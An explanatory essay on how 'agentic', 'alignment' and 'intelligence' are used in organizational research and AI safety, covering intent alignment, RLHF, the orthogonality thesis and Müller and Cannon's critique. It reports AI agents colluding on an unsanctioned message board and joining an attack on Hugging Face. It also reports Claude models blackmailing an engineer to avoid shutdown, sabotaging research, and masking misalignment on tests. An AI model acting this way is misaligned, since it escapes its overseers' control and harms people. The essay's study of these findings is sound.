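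The omission doesn't affect Botti's main argument, that "agentic AI" is largely a new label for ideas that agent researchers developed decades ago. But it weakens the suggestion that, in the strict sense, calling an AI system agentic means that it acts autonomously and with intention, because that is only one of the word's two established senses. OpenAI's definition has elements of both, since its agents work independently, like the people Bandura describes, but on someone else's behalf, like those Milgram describes.

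Bent describes Whitt's (2024) attempt to name the two ideas separately. "Agenticity" is how well a system can achieve complex goals with limited supervision, and "agentiality" is how far it has authority to represent the user. An assistant that is skilled at negotiating contracts but not authorized to sign them could have high agenticity and no agentiality.

AI companies also use "agentic" in different ways. Anthropic's term "agentic systems" covers both workflows and agents, so a workflow is agentic but not an agent. LangChain treats "agentic" as a matter of degree. The more the model decides what the system does, the more agentic the system is.

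### How many agents?

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, was counting runs. Each transcript recorded the actions and reasoning of one copy of a model working on one task. Other ways of counting give very different answers:

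| What counts as one agent | Number |
|---|---|
| A model | 2, as far as METR could tell |
| A run that used the message board | About 1,200 |
| Any run in the same experiments | Tens of thousands |
| A group working toward a shared aim | Arguably 1 |

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and the other 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting models helps explain why the agents behaved alike. METR suggests they may have understood one another's cryptic messages because they were copies of the same or similar models. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack. This is weaker evidence about AI systems in general than the same result from 533 people would be about people, because almost all of these choices came from two models.

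Counting each run as an agent makes sense for working out who did what, since each run had its own task and budget. But it isn't always clear where one agent stops and another starts. Some runs had the same task, and the agents called these "exact duplicates". One run passed its notes to a duplicate with a larger budget, which then took over its research. METR counts these as two agents, but someone interested in the project might see them as one worker continuing under a new name.

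There is also a case for treating the whole group as an agent in the safety sense. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for what METR calls the "collective", which a shared goal explains better than separate goals. But the agents also duplicated work and sometimes conflicted, so a shared goal doesn't explain everything they did. The intentional stance can be useful for both a group and its members, just as one can predict both a football team's tactics and a player's next pass.

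It is also unclear how to count the agents in ordinary products. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for "hello" in Spanish, French and Italian, and a manager agent calls a separate agent for each language. The user deals with one assistant, but the developer has built four agents. If a thousand people use it at once, a company could correctly report one agent, four or several thousand, depending on the definition.

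## "Alignment": fit within a firm, matched incentives, or an AI system's values

Alignment is a relation, but people who use the word often leave out what is aligned, what it is aligned with, or who judges. A car's wheels are aligned when they match the angles the manufacturer specified, which a mechanic can check with a gauge. For a firm, a contract or a language model, these details depend on the field, and even two AI papers about the same model can differ on them.

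### Strategic alignment

In organizational research, the parts of a firm are aligned with one another. Henderson and Venkatraman (1990), in *Strategic Alignment*, set out a well-known model of this at a time when managers were starting to see information technology (IT) as a source of competitive advantage and not just a way to run the payroll. The model divides a firm's choices into four domains, each with three dimensions:

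| | Facing the market | Inside the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Business | **Business strategy:** what the firm sells, what it does better than rivals, and its alliances and joint ventures | **Organization:** structure and roles, workflows, and skills |
| Technology | **IT strategy:** which technologies matter to it, what they must be good at, and how it obtains them | **IT infrastructure:** data and applications, the work of building and running systems, and skills |

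The two technology domains are easy to confuse. Eastman Kodak's decision to hand its data centers to IBM was a choice between making and buying, which belongs to IT strategy. Whether Kodak's programmers should work in one central office or in each business unit is a question about internal organization.

Henderson and Venkatraman call a link between two domains "bivariate fit" and a sequence of three "cross-domain alignment". They reserve "strategic alignment" for a process that covers all four domains. American Express is an example of cross-domain alignment. Its cardholders liked getting copies of their receipts with each monthly bill, but storing and sending the paper slips was becoming too expensive. To keep the service, the company adopted optical scanning and laser printing, and then had to change the systems its IT department ran. The sequence goes from business strategy to IT strategy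 to IT infrastructure, and takes the rest of the organization as given.

Henderson and Venkatraman predicted that planning across three domains would work better than planning across two, and that a complete process would work better still. They had not yet tested this, but they describe one company whose planning involved all four domains and still disappointed its managers. The planners went from IT strategy to business strategy to organization, and then from business strategy to organization to IT infrastructure. They checked the link between business strategy and organization twice, but never checked whether the company's systems could deliver the IT strategy. Problems in moving from old systems to new ones contributed heavily to the project's failure.

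Managers judge strategic alignment by how well the firm performs, regardless of whether its strategy is good for anyone else. A cigarette company is strategically aligned if its staff, workflows and computers all suit its plan to sell more cigarettes.

Measuring this fit requires a further choice. A researcher might ask managers to rate from 1 to 5 how much their strategy emphasizes low costs, and how much their IT helps to keep costs low. One way to combine the answers is to take the difference, so that a smaller number means a better match. Another is to multiply them, on the theory that each strengthens the effect of the other. With invented ratings, the two methods can rank the same firms in opposite orders:

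| | Strategy's emphasis on low costs | IT's support for low costs | Difference | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Firm B | 5 | 4 | 1 | 20 |

Firm A is better aligned if alignment is measured by the difference, and Firm B if it is measured by the product. In a 1989 article on fit, Venkatraman distinguished six meanings of the word and argued that researchers should choose a statistical test that matches the meaning they have in mind. Otherwise, two studies in the same field might seem to disagree about whether alignment raises profits when they have measured different things under the same name.

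Some researchers also object that tight fit can make a firm rigid, though the evidence doesn't support this as a general rule. Suppose the shopping platform has built its ranking software, staff bonuses and contracts around commissions, and a regulator then bans commissions. The platform can't change one part without disturbing the rest, whereas a more loosely organized rival would have less to undo. Henderson and Venkatraman partly anticipate this objection by comparing alignment to "shooting at a moving target". But Tallon and Pinsonneault (2011) surveyed executives in 241 firms and found that better-aligned firms tended to be more agile. Good management may explain both, but this correlation would be surprising if alignment usually made firms slow to change.

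### Incentive alignment

Strategic alignment is a fit between parts, most of which, such as a database or a reporting structure, have no desires. Incentive alignment involves a party that has desires, and it makes what is best for that party coincide with what someone else wants without changing those desires. In the earlier example, the contract became incentive compatible when the bonus for finding water reached $25,000, and the driller agreed to survey the land. The driller still disliked the effort and didn't care whether the landowner had water.

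*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies this idea to companies that employ both people and AI systems. Harré uses the term "agential-alignment problem" for the task of getting both to serve the organization's objectives instead of their own narrow interests. Harré proposes rules that change how members of the organization interact so that cooperating benefits them.

A fine is a simple rule of this kind. Suppose two managers can each share their customer data or keep it to themselves, with these payoffs:

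| | The other manager shares | The other manager doesn't share |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 3 | 0 |
| Keep the data | 5 | 1 |
| Keep the data and pay a fine of 2.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

Without a fine, each manager does better by keeping the data, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Any fine above 2 makes sharing the better choice in both columns. But the fine doesn't make either manager care about the other's results, and if the company stops collecting it, both will go back to keeping their data.

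Harré treats human and AI agents alike in this respect. That is reasonable for a finished program that already maximizes some score, such as trading profits. But rewards during training differ from fines because the training algorithm uses the rewards to alter the program, which may keep its new behavior after they stop. "We aligned the system's rewards with the company's goals" could therefore describe an incentive that works only while the rewards continue, or a lasting change in the system. Harré defines alignment terms in a box near the beginning of the paper, which lowers the risk that readers will confuse the two meanings.

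### Value alignment and intent alignment

People worried about the purposes of machines before the term "AI alignment" existed. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (2025) opens with a 1960 passage by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Wiener wrote that if people use a machine they can't effectively interfere with, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want.

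Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, popularized the phrase "value alignment" in the mid-2010s for the problem of aligning a machine's objective with human values. A highly capable agent may sacrifice things people care about if its objective leaves them out.

In 2016 Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this into a mathematical game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows at the start what earns it. The robot has to work this out, partly by watching what the person does. If it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring that person coffee rather than copy the desire and want coffee for itself. Unlike the landowner and the driller, the person and the robot have no separate interests for a contract to reconcile.

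Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a narrower definition in a 2018 essay, *Clarifying "AI alignment"*. Under his definition, an AI system is aligned with an operator if it is *trying* to do what the operator wants. In his example, an assistant buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. The assistant made a mistake, but it is still aligned because it was trying to get what the operator wanted.

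This definition, often called intent alignment, separates motives from results. A shopping assistant that looks for the best shoes but misreads the size chart is aligned, even though the shoes don't fit. If another assistant recommends whichever pair pays the highest commission, it isn't aligned with the buyer, even when that pair happens to be the best. The definition also makes it hard to judge alignment from a few good outcomes, because both assistants can recommend the same shoes as long as the best pair also pays the highest commission.

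Intent alignment doesn't require the operator's wishes to be good, so a system that tries to help a thief is aligned with the thief. In *Disentangling AI Alignment*, Baum (2025) proposes a taxonomy of alignment and wants artificial agents to meet society's broader normative expectations as well as being safe. The thief's assistant would fail that standard but fully meet Christiano's. We don't need to settle which standard deserves the name, but anyone who promises "aligned AI" should say which one they mean.

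### Alignment as something developers do

As chatbots spread, "alignment" also came to mean a stage of training. A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and avoid harmful replies. Many developers call this later stage the alignment phase.

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. From these choices, developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r. In the standard version, the scores of answers A and B predict how often people will prefer A:

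P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. If the scores are equal, it predicts 50%. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

The scores record which answers people chose, but not why. If raters tend to prefer replies that flatter them, flattery will score well, even if the same people would say on reflection that they wanted honest advice. The procedure can therefore work as designed without producing a system aligned in Russell's or Christiano's sense.

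*Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) describes learning from human feedback as the backbone of "technical alignment". It focuses mainly on the company decisions behind that process, which in practice determine who judges whether a product is aligned. These include how to choose, pay and instruct the raters, what to do when they disagree, and whether an AI system could do some of the rating instead. More than one company may be involved. A firm that sells a device with a built-in chatbot might control the data from its customers' conversations, while the developer of the underlying model controls the training algorithm.

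In *The problem of alignment*, Hristova, Magee and Soldatic (2024) describe alignment in this sense as imposing norms on a statistical model. They asked ChatGPT to act as an editor, gave it fragments of James Joyce's *Ulysses*, and examined how it removed language it treated as anomalous. These corrections might suit a business report, but *Ulysses* is famous for breaking the conventions that the chatbot was restoring. Whether the chatbot behaved well depends on who wanted the text edited and why, which general training on raters' preferences can't fully anticipate. Hristova and colleagues also point out that users adapt to chatbots, for example by learning to phrase their requests differently.

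The main uses of the word give different answers to the three questions:

| Use | What is aligned? | With what? | Who judges? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic alignment | The parts of a firm | One another | Managers, by the firm's performance |
| Incentive alignment | A self-interested party's best choice | What another party wants | The party that sets the rewards |
| Value alignment (Russell) | A machine's objective | Human values | In principle, the people who hold those values |
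| Intent alignment (Christiano) | What an AI system is trying to do | What its operator wants | Anyone who can find out what the system is trying to do |
| Alignment training | A model's answers | Raters' choices or written principles | The raters, and the company that instructs them |

### Is "alignment" an empty signifier?

In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) criticise "alignment" as an "empty signifier", the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's term for a word with no fixed meaning that different groups can rally around because each gives it its own meaning. This is a stronger criticism than saying that the word has several meanings. Laclau thought that such words help powerful groups present their own aims as everyone's. Kirk and colleagues see a parallel in the phrase "aligned with human values", which few people would object to but which doesn't specify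 whose values, or how anyone would check.

A developer who collects data to train a model has to be more specific, because raters need a question to answer. Kirk and colleagues sort existing datasets by whether the creators asked raters about quality in general or about named traits, and by whether they defined their terms or let the raters interpret them.

| | Creators define the terms | Raters interpret the terms |
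|---|---|---|
| General quality | OpenAI asked which summary of a text was best, and explained in detail what makes a summary good | A public website asks visitors which of two chatbots' answers is better |
| Named traits | Google asked about safety, which it defined by objectives drawn from its own AI principles | Anthropic asked which answers were helpful and harmless, but mostly let the raters decide what these words meant |

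The choice affects what a disagreement between raters means. If Google's raters disagree about whether an answer is safe, at least one of them has probably misapplied the definition, so the company can reasonably go with the majority. Anthropic's raters may disagree about what is harmful simply because they have different values, and going with the majority would discard some of what the researchers set out to collect.

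Kirk and colleagues accuse one early OpenAI paper of inconsistency. On a single page, it describes judging a summary as "subjective and multidimensional" and also discusses treating disagreement as noise that more labels might average out. The charge is a little harsh. The paper puts "noise" in quotation marks and warns that averaging wouldn't solve every practical difficulty, so the OpenAI researchers seem to have noticed the problem.

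"Empty" is also too strong for much of the research. In a footnote, Kirk and colleagues list papers, including Christiano's essay, that aim to align AI with people's wants, motives, goals, expectations, stated preferences, idealized preferences or norms of communication. These targets differ, but most are definite enough to argue about, so "alignment" seems to have many meanings rather than none. "Empty" fits better when researchers leave their raters to decide what the word means. One team asked people how far they agreed that a text was "aligned with the human value" of, for example, morality, and gave no further definition.

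This kind of vagueness seems common. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most don't define "values" and instead rely heavily on preferences. This is a real gap, because someone might prefer an answer for being short, polite or familiar, which reveals little about what the person values. A paper that doesn't define "values" may still have good evidence that people preferred a new model's answers, but that evidence isn't enough to conclude that the model shares human values.

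Kirk and colleagues accept that some terms don't need definitions. They quote an eighteenth-century Polish dictionary that defined a horse by saying that everyone can see what a horse is. Raters can compare the lengths of two answers without a definition of "length", and most will agree that a chatbot shouldn't encourage murder. Definitions matter most where reasonable people disagree. Kirk and colleagues also make a political argument, that vague talk of alignment lets American companies pass off their own values as universal. This is plausible when a handful of American raters supply the judgments, but showing that it has happened would require evidence about how the resulting models treat people with other values, which a survey of datasets can't provide.

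### Four senses inside one field

Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025), in *Desired behaviors*, separate four senses of "alignment" in work on language models alone:

- **Matching sequences:** a technical sense from the modeling of sequences. In machine translation, for instance, a program has to align each French word with the English words that correspond to it.
- **Evaluating outputs:** a judgment about whether the text that a model produces is ethically acceptable.
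- **Changing behavior:** the use of further training to bring outside values into a model and reduce undesired behavior.
- **Preventing catastrophe:** the philosophical problem of ensuring that a very powerful AI system doesn't threaten humanity's existence.

The last two senses of "alignment" are easier to confuse than the others because they are closer in meaning. A company that trains its chatbot to stop insulting people may call this progress in alignment. This doesn't necessarily bring the company nearer to controlling a system that can outwit its developers, although it might if the same methods work in both cases.

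*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". The title and the description are compatible, because today's models can behave well even if nobody knows whether today's methods will work on much more capable ones. Someone who read only one of them could misunderstand the researcher's view.

Schwerzmann and Campolo think the senses share a concern with control. Developers train a model on one objective, people use it in settings with their own expectations, and alignment is supposed to close the gap. They object that this focus on control weakens people's ability to make deeper ethical judgments and to decide politically how to live with AI. The objection has some force when a company treats "is it aligned?" as the only question that matters about a product. But it's unclear why alignment research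 would stop a city council from discussing whether its schools should use chatbots at all, however well the chatbots behave.

### When the training works but the property is missing

The use of one word for both the training and its intended result invites this argument:

1. The developers have aligned the model.
2. An aligned model acts on the values that its developers intended.
3. So the model acts on the values that its developers intended.

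In the first line, "aligned" means that the developers put the model through a process, while in the second it refers to a property they hope the process produces. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a model can go through the process without gaining much of the property.

Kutasov and colleagues started from a study in which models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 models, sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers think the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while in the dilemmas the model had tools and could act on its own.

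They gave one of these models, Claude Sonnet 4, different kinds of extra training. They then measured how often it misbehaved across three tests, which gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

| Extra training | Misbehavior on the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that discuss the ethics of the choice | About 3% |
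| Nearly three times as much of the same material | About 1% |
| A much smaller set of chats in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice | About 1% |
| Advice chats without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

The 15% is surprising because every example showed the right behavior in a situation very like the test. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that showing the model good reasons for an action helps much more than showing it the action alone. The last row supports this. In the full version of the advice training, Claude rewrote each response to fit its "constitution", Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave and why. Leaving out that step removed most of the benefit.

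Both methods reached about 1% on these tests, but the model trained on advice did best on a broader automated assessment. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests had lowered the test scores without reducing misbehavior on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect while leaving much of it in place.

Anthropic saw something similar in its products. After it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas, the model's rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from that training, the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't had the same training. In another experiment, which used a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that training may have tied some of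 its good behavior to the character of Claude and not to the model in general.

Some training did carry over to very different situations. Besides the advice chats, the researchers tried documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. A large set of these cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, though the stories weren't about blackmail. Adding tool descriptions to the old safety chats also helped, even when the tools were useless for the task.

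These results are about older models and mostly about fictional situations, and the wider audits were also tests. Doing well on all of them is better evidence that a model has good intentions than doing well on one, but nobody has observed its intentions directly. The more successful methods show that training can bring a model closer to what its developers intended, but the first line of the argument above isn't enough to establish the last.

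Kutasov and colleagues don't make that argument. They call the process "alignment training" and report the result as a rate of misalignment on a named test. If a company told its customers only that it had "aligned" its model, they couldn't tell whether it meant the process or the result.

### Aligning a team and aligning an economy

The organizational and AI safety senses can conflict when AI agents work as a team. An organizational researcher might call a team aligned if its members' roles and plans fit together, while an AI safety researcher would ask whether the team acts on the goals that people intended. A team may run smoothly because every agent sticks to its role and trusts the others to do theirs, but those same habits may mean that nobody checks for danger. Good coordination would then not be evidence that the team is safe.

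O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, apply the word to the economy as a whole. They define the usual alignment problem as ensuring that AI systems behave consistently with human intentions and values. They argue that the economy is misaligned too, because it is geared towards growth instead of human wellbeing and environmental sustainability. As evidence, they cite research that humanity has crossed seven of nine "planetary boundaries", environmental limits within which development is thought to be safe, while billions of people can't meet their essential needs. They conclude that AI systems developed in such an economy are unlikely to be aligned with wellbeing and sustainability either.

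O'Neill and colleagues make the change of sense explicit by giving the economic problem its own name and saying what the economy should be aligned with. They also use the word in a third sense, calling the incentives behind AI development, such as competition and profit, "misaligned" with safety. They don't define this use, but its meaning is clear from context.

Without the word "aligned", the argument is that the economy aims at growth, so AI built within it will probably not serve human wellbeing. This conclusion needs a connecting step, and the paper suggests two. One is that companies in a hurry to make money will neglect safety. This is a plausible claim about incentives, and it supports the cautious conclusion that AI developed under such pressure is less likely to be safe.

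The other step, that developers would be "training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal", is much more doubtful. A company that wants to grow can train a model to translate letters or diagnose diseases without giving it any goal about growth. O'Neill and colleagues also write that the economic system must be aligned with human values before AI can be. If alignment means getting a model to act as its developers intended, that claim is too strong. Researchers at Anthropic, a company in the existing economy, greatly reduced Claude's misbehavior on several tests by changing only its training data.

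The claim is easier to defend if alignment means serving wellbeing and sustainability in general, the sense O'Neill and colleagues care about most. An assistant that orders every pair of shoes its user asks for is aligned in Christiano's sense. If a billion people use one and buy more as a result, the environment may suffer even though every assistant did what its user asked. Training assistants to follow users' wishes more closely wouldn't solve that problem, but the caps on resource use that O'Neill and colleagues propose might.

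## "Intelligence": its meanings, and whether the argument for existential risk mixes two of them

Whether an AI system could be both very intelligent and badly aligned depends partly on what "intelligence" means. Psychologists usually measure it by comparing people with one another. AI researchers tend to mean the ability to achieve goals or to learn quickly, and organizational researchers apply the word to companies and teams. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argues that the standard case for thinking AI could wipe out humanity works only if the word changes meaning partway through.

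### The general factor in human test scores

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, report this positive correlation among scores in reasoning, language, spatial thinking and pattern recognition. In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, contributes to performance on all these tests.

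Suppose a thousand people take five tests, and the scores on any two tests correlate at 0.3. One common statistical method looks for the weighted total that captures as much of the variation in all five scores as possible. When every correlation is the same, the share it captures is:

[1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3] / 5 = 0.44

One number therefore accounts for 44% of the variation. If the tests were unrelated, no single number could account for more than 20%.

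Many psychologists picture a hierarchy with the general factor, g, at the top and more specialized abilities below it, so someone with an average g might still be an unusually good musician. The psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has built up. A teenager may match an adult in fluid intelligence but usually has less crystallized intelligence.

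Because g summarizes how people differ, it makes sense only for a population. If everyone had identical scores, there would be no g to measure, but people could still reason and plan. AI researchers use "general intelligence" to mean ability across a wide range of tasks. Someone with a low g can still hold a conversation, cook dinner and plan a trip, so they have a lot of general intelligence in the AI sense.

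Treating findings about g as findings about general intelligence in machines would be a jingle fallacy, the mistake of assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. Some writers on advanced AI avoid this by saying that human tests won't apply. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) describes superintelligence as the level at which traditional measures such as IQ stop being meaningful.

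### Achieving goals in many environments

The psychologist Robert Sternberg remarked that there seemed to be almost as many definitions of intelligence as experts asked to give one. Legg and Hutter collected dozens of them and found that most involved an individual dealing with an environment, succeeding at some goal, and coping with situations that nobody could fully anticipate. They concluded that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

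They then turned this into a formula, using "agent" as reinforcement learning researchers do. The intelligence of an agent with policy π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

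Suppose there were only two environments, a simple game with a 2-bit program and a complicated game with a 5-bit program. (Real programs are far longer.) The simple game has a weight of 1/4 and the complicated one a weight of 1/32:

| | Reward in the simple game | Reward in the complicated game | Plain average | Legg-Hutter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.225 + 0.003 = 0.228 |
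| Agent B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.150 + 0.031 = 0.181 |

Agent A counts as more intelligent, although B has a higher average and plays the complicated game perfectly.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Two economists, Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the idea of judging decisions across many environments but reject this justification. They know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely than complex ones, and point out that people disagree about what "simple" means. Even a count of bits depends on the programming language. In a language with a ready-made command for the complicated game, B could have the higher score.

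Dominitz and Manski prefer to start from decision theory. Choosing an option is plainly unintelligent if another option does at least as well in every possible situation and better in some. But this test usually leaves several options, each best in different situations, with no uniquely right way to choose between them. The same is true of the two agents. Each beats the other at one game, so anyone who ranks them has to decide how much each game matters.

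The measure is also hard to use because no program can calculate it exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. They approximated it by testing programs in a random sample of environments.

The formula takes goals as given. An agent scores higher by collecting more reward and gets no credit for asking whether the reward is worth collecting. The formula therefore clearly measures instrumental intelligence, but in a broad sense, because it covers every environment, not just chess or Go.

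### Learning efficiently

Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child can do less but may learn faster. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. By this definition, a system is more intelligent the less built-in knowledge and practice it needs to master tasks, and the more those tasks differ from anything it has seen. A chess program that has played millions of practice games might beat a club player who has played only a few thousand, but the club player may have learned chess much more efficiently.

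ARC-AGI-3, a test based on this idea, puts players in unfamiliar games without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. A high score shows that a system can achieve goals in new environments, which is what Legg and Hutter care about. Chollet's definition also takes into account the system's prior knowledge and experience, including everything a model learned in training, which a score on the games alone doesn't measure. Suppose a model scores much better when its developers adapt the test setup to suit it. If the new setup gives the model useful knowledge about the games, the definition would discount some of the gain. If it only helps the model keep track of what it has already tried, the model is still doing the learning itself.

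### Intelligent organizations and groups

In organizational research, "intelligence" has sometimes meant information, as in "military intelligence". Harold Wilensky's *Organizational Intelligence* (1967) is about how governments and companies gather, interpret and pass on the information they need for decisions. Later researchers, such as Mary Ann Glynn in 1996, used "organizational intelligence" to mean an organization's ability to use information purposefully and adapt to its surroundings. A company full of brilliant engineers can do badly by this standard if the engineers know a product is dangerous but the news never reaches the managers who could withdraw it.

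In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) tested whether groups have something like g. They had 699 people work in groups of two to five on tasks such as brainstorming, solving visual puzzles and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single factor, which the researchers called c, accounted for 43% of the variation between groups in one study and 44% in another. By comparison, g typically accounts for 30% to 50% of the variation between individuals.

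The group's c score had only a weak relation to how intelligent its members were:

| Feature of the group | Correlation with c |
|---|---|
| Average intelligence of the members | 0.15 |
| Intelligence of the highest-scoring member | 0.19 |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 |
| Average skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes | 0.26 |
| How unequally members shared the talking | −0.41 |

Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalyzed the evidence for these results and found little support for a single factor. Bates and Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people and found that members' individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Neither turn-taking nor the number of women had the predicted effect. If Bates and Gupta are right, c is mostly a jangle, a new name for how able a group's members are.

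Christoph Riedl and colleagues (2021) then pooled 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and again found a robust factor. How the members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. This is good evidence that some groups are better than others at many kinds of task. But Woolley also worked on this study, so an independent one of similar size would help settle how much of the advantage comes from the members' own ability.

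The collective intelligence factor, c, is a property of the group and not of any one member, just as efficiency in Gode and Sunder's markets with zero-intelligence traders is a property of the market. The argument for existential risk concerns the intelligence and possible goals of a single system, or of many copies working together.

### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has done most to develop that argument. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he claims that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. On this view, a highly intelligent machine could have the only final goal of maximizing the number of paperclips. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis, because a point on a graph can move along one of two orthogonal axes without moving along the other.

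Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a machine that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about what is possible. In a footnote, Bostrom says it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligent system a chosen goal would be easy in practice.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" in an instrumental sense, to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve one's ends. He deliberately chose the word over "rationality", because some philosophers think that certain preferences are irrational in themselves. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom takes no side on whether this man is irrational, because the man could still be extremely good at getting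 what he wants.

### Müller and Cannon's charge

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk roughly as follows:

1. AI may well become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI is an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon call line 1 the singularity claim and line 2 the orthogonality thesis. They make clear that by "singularity" they mean machines overtaking people. Eden notes that some writers use the word this way, while others use it for people who enhance themselves with technology. Eden blames this ambiguity for "endless confusion" and cites articles that mixed up the two meanings.

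In a later book, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Müller and Cannon take this to mean general intelligence, a mind like ours but with more of everything. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon accept each premise in its own sense of "intelligence", but argue that the two premises then don't combine to support the conclusion. Saying that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence wouldn't help, because the orthogonality thesis would still cover only the instrumental part of the superintelligent mind.

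Müller and Cannon next try using general intelligence in both premises. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as a waste of a life. A mind that far exceeds ours in every domain should be able to do the same, so they think the orthogonality thesis would need substantial new arguments.

If both lines refer to instrumental intelligence, the problem is instead with the singularity claim. AlphaGo plays Go better than any person, but it can't threaten anyone because it can't do anything else. To become dangerous, a game-playing machine would have to consider things outside the game and take into account, for instance, that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon compare this to the difference between a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, and a general,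 who keeps redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They regard this ability to reframe a problem as a mark of general intelligence.

If the machine can step back that far, they ask, why would it stop before it questions its goal? To make the problem vivid, they imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo and list thoughts that it might have. Some of them, in paraphrase, are:

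| Thoughts the risk argument relies on | Thoughts the risk argument seems to exclude |
|---|---|
| I can't win if someone turns me off | Some things matter more than my winning |
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent | Winning by skill is more honorable than winning by bribery |
| Killing everyone would improve my chances | Stabbing my opponent would hurt her, so I should avoid it |

Müller and Cannon find the line between the columns arbitrary. They consider two assumptions that could repair the argument. The first is that no goal is better than another, so there is nothing for the machine to discover. The second is that the machine could discover what is right without being moved to do it. They think both assumptions need a defense that the standard argument doesn't provide.

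They accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people design or use it badly, and say that some other argument for existential risk may be sound.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that instrumental intelligence is enough for the whole argument. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, starts with four possibilities that Müller and Cannon raise about why a superintelligent AI might keep a terrible goal:

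| Possibility | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
| It can't reflect on its goals | No, because a superintelligent AI can by definition do any thinking that people can |
| It can reflect on them but doesn't | It will often reflect on intermediate goals, but how often it reflects on final goals is an open question |
| It reflects on them but never revises them | Largely true, except in some unusual situations |
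| It revises them but doesn't act on the new ones | No, because an AI's goal just is what it acts to achieve |

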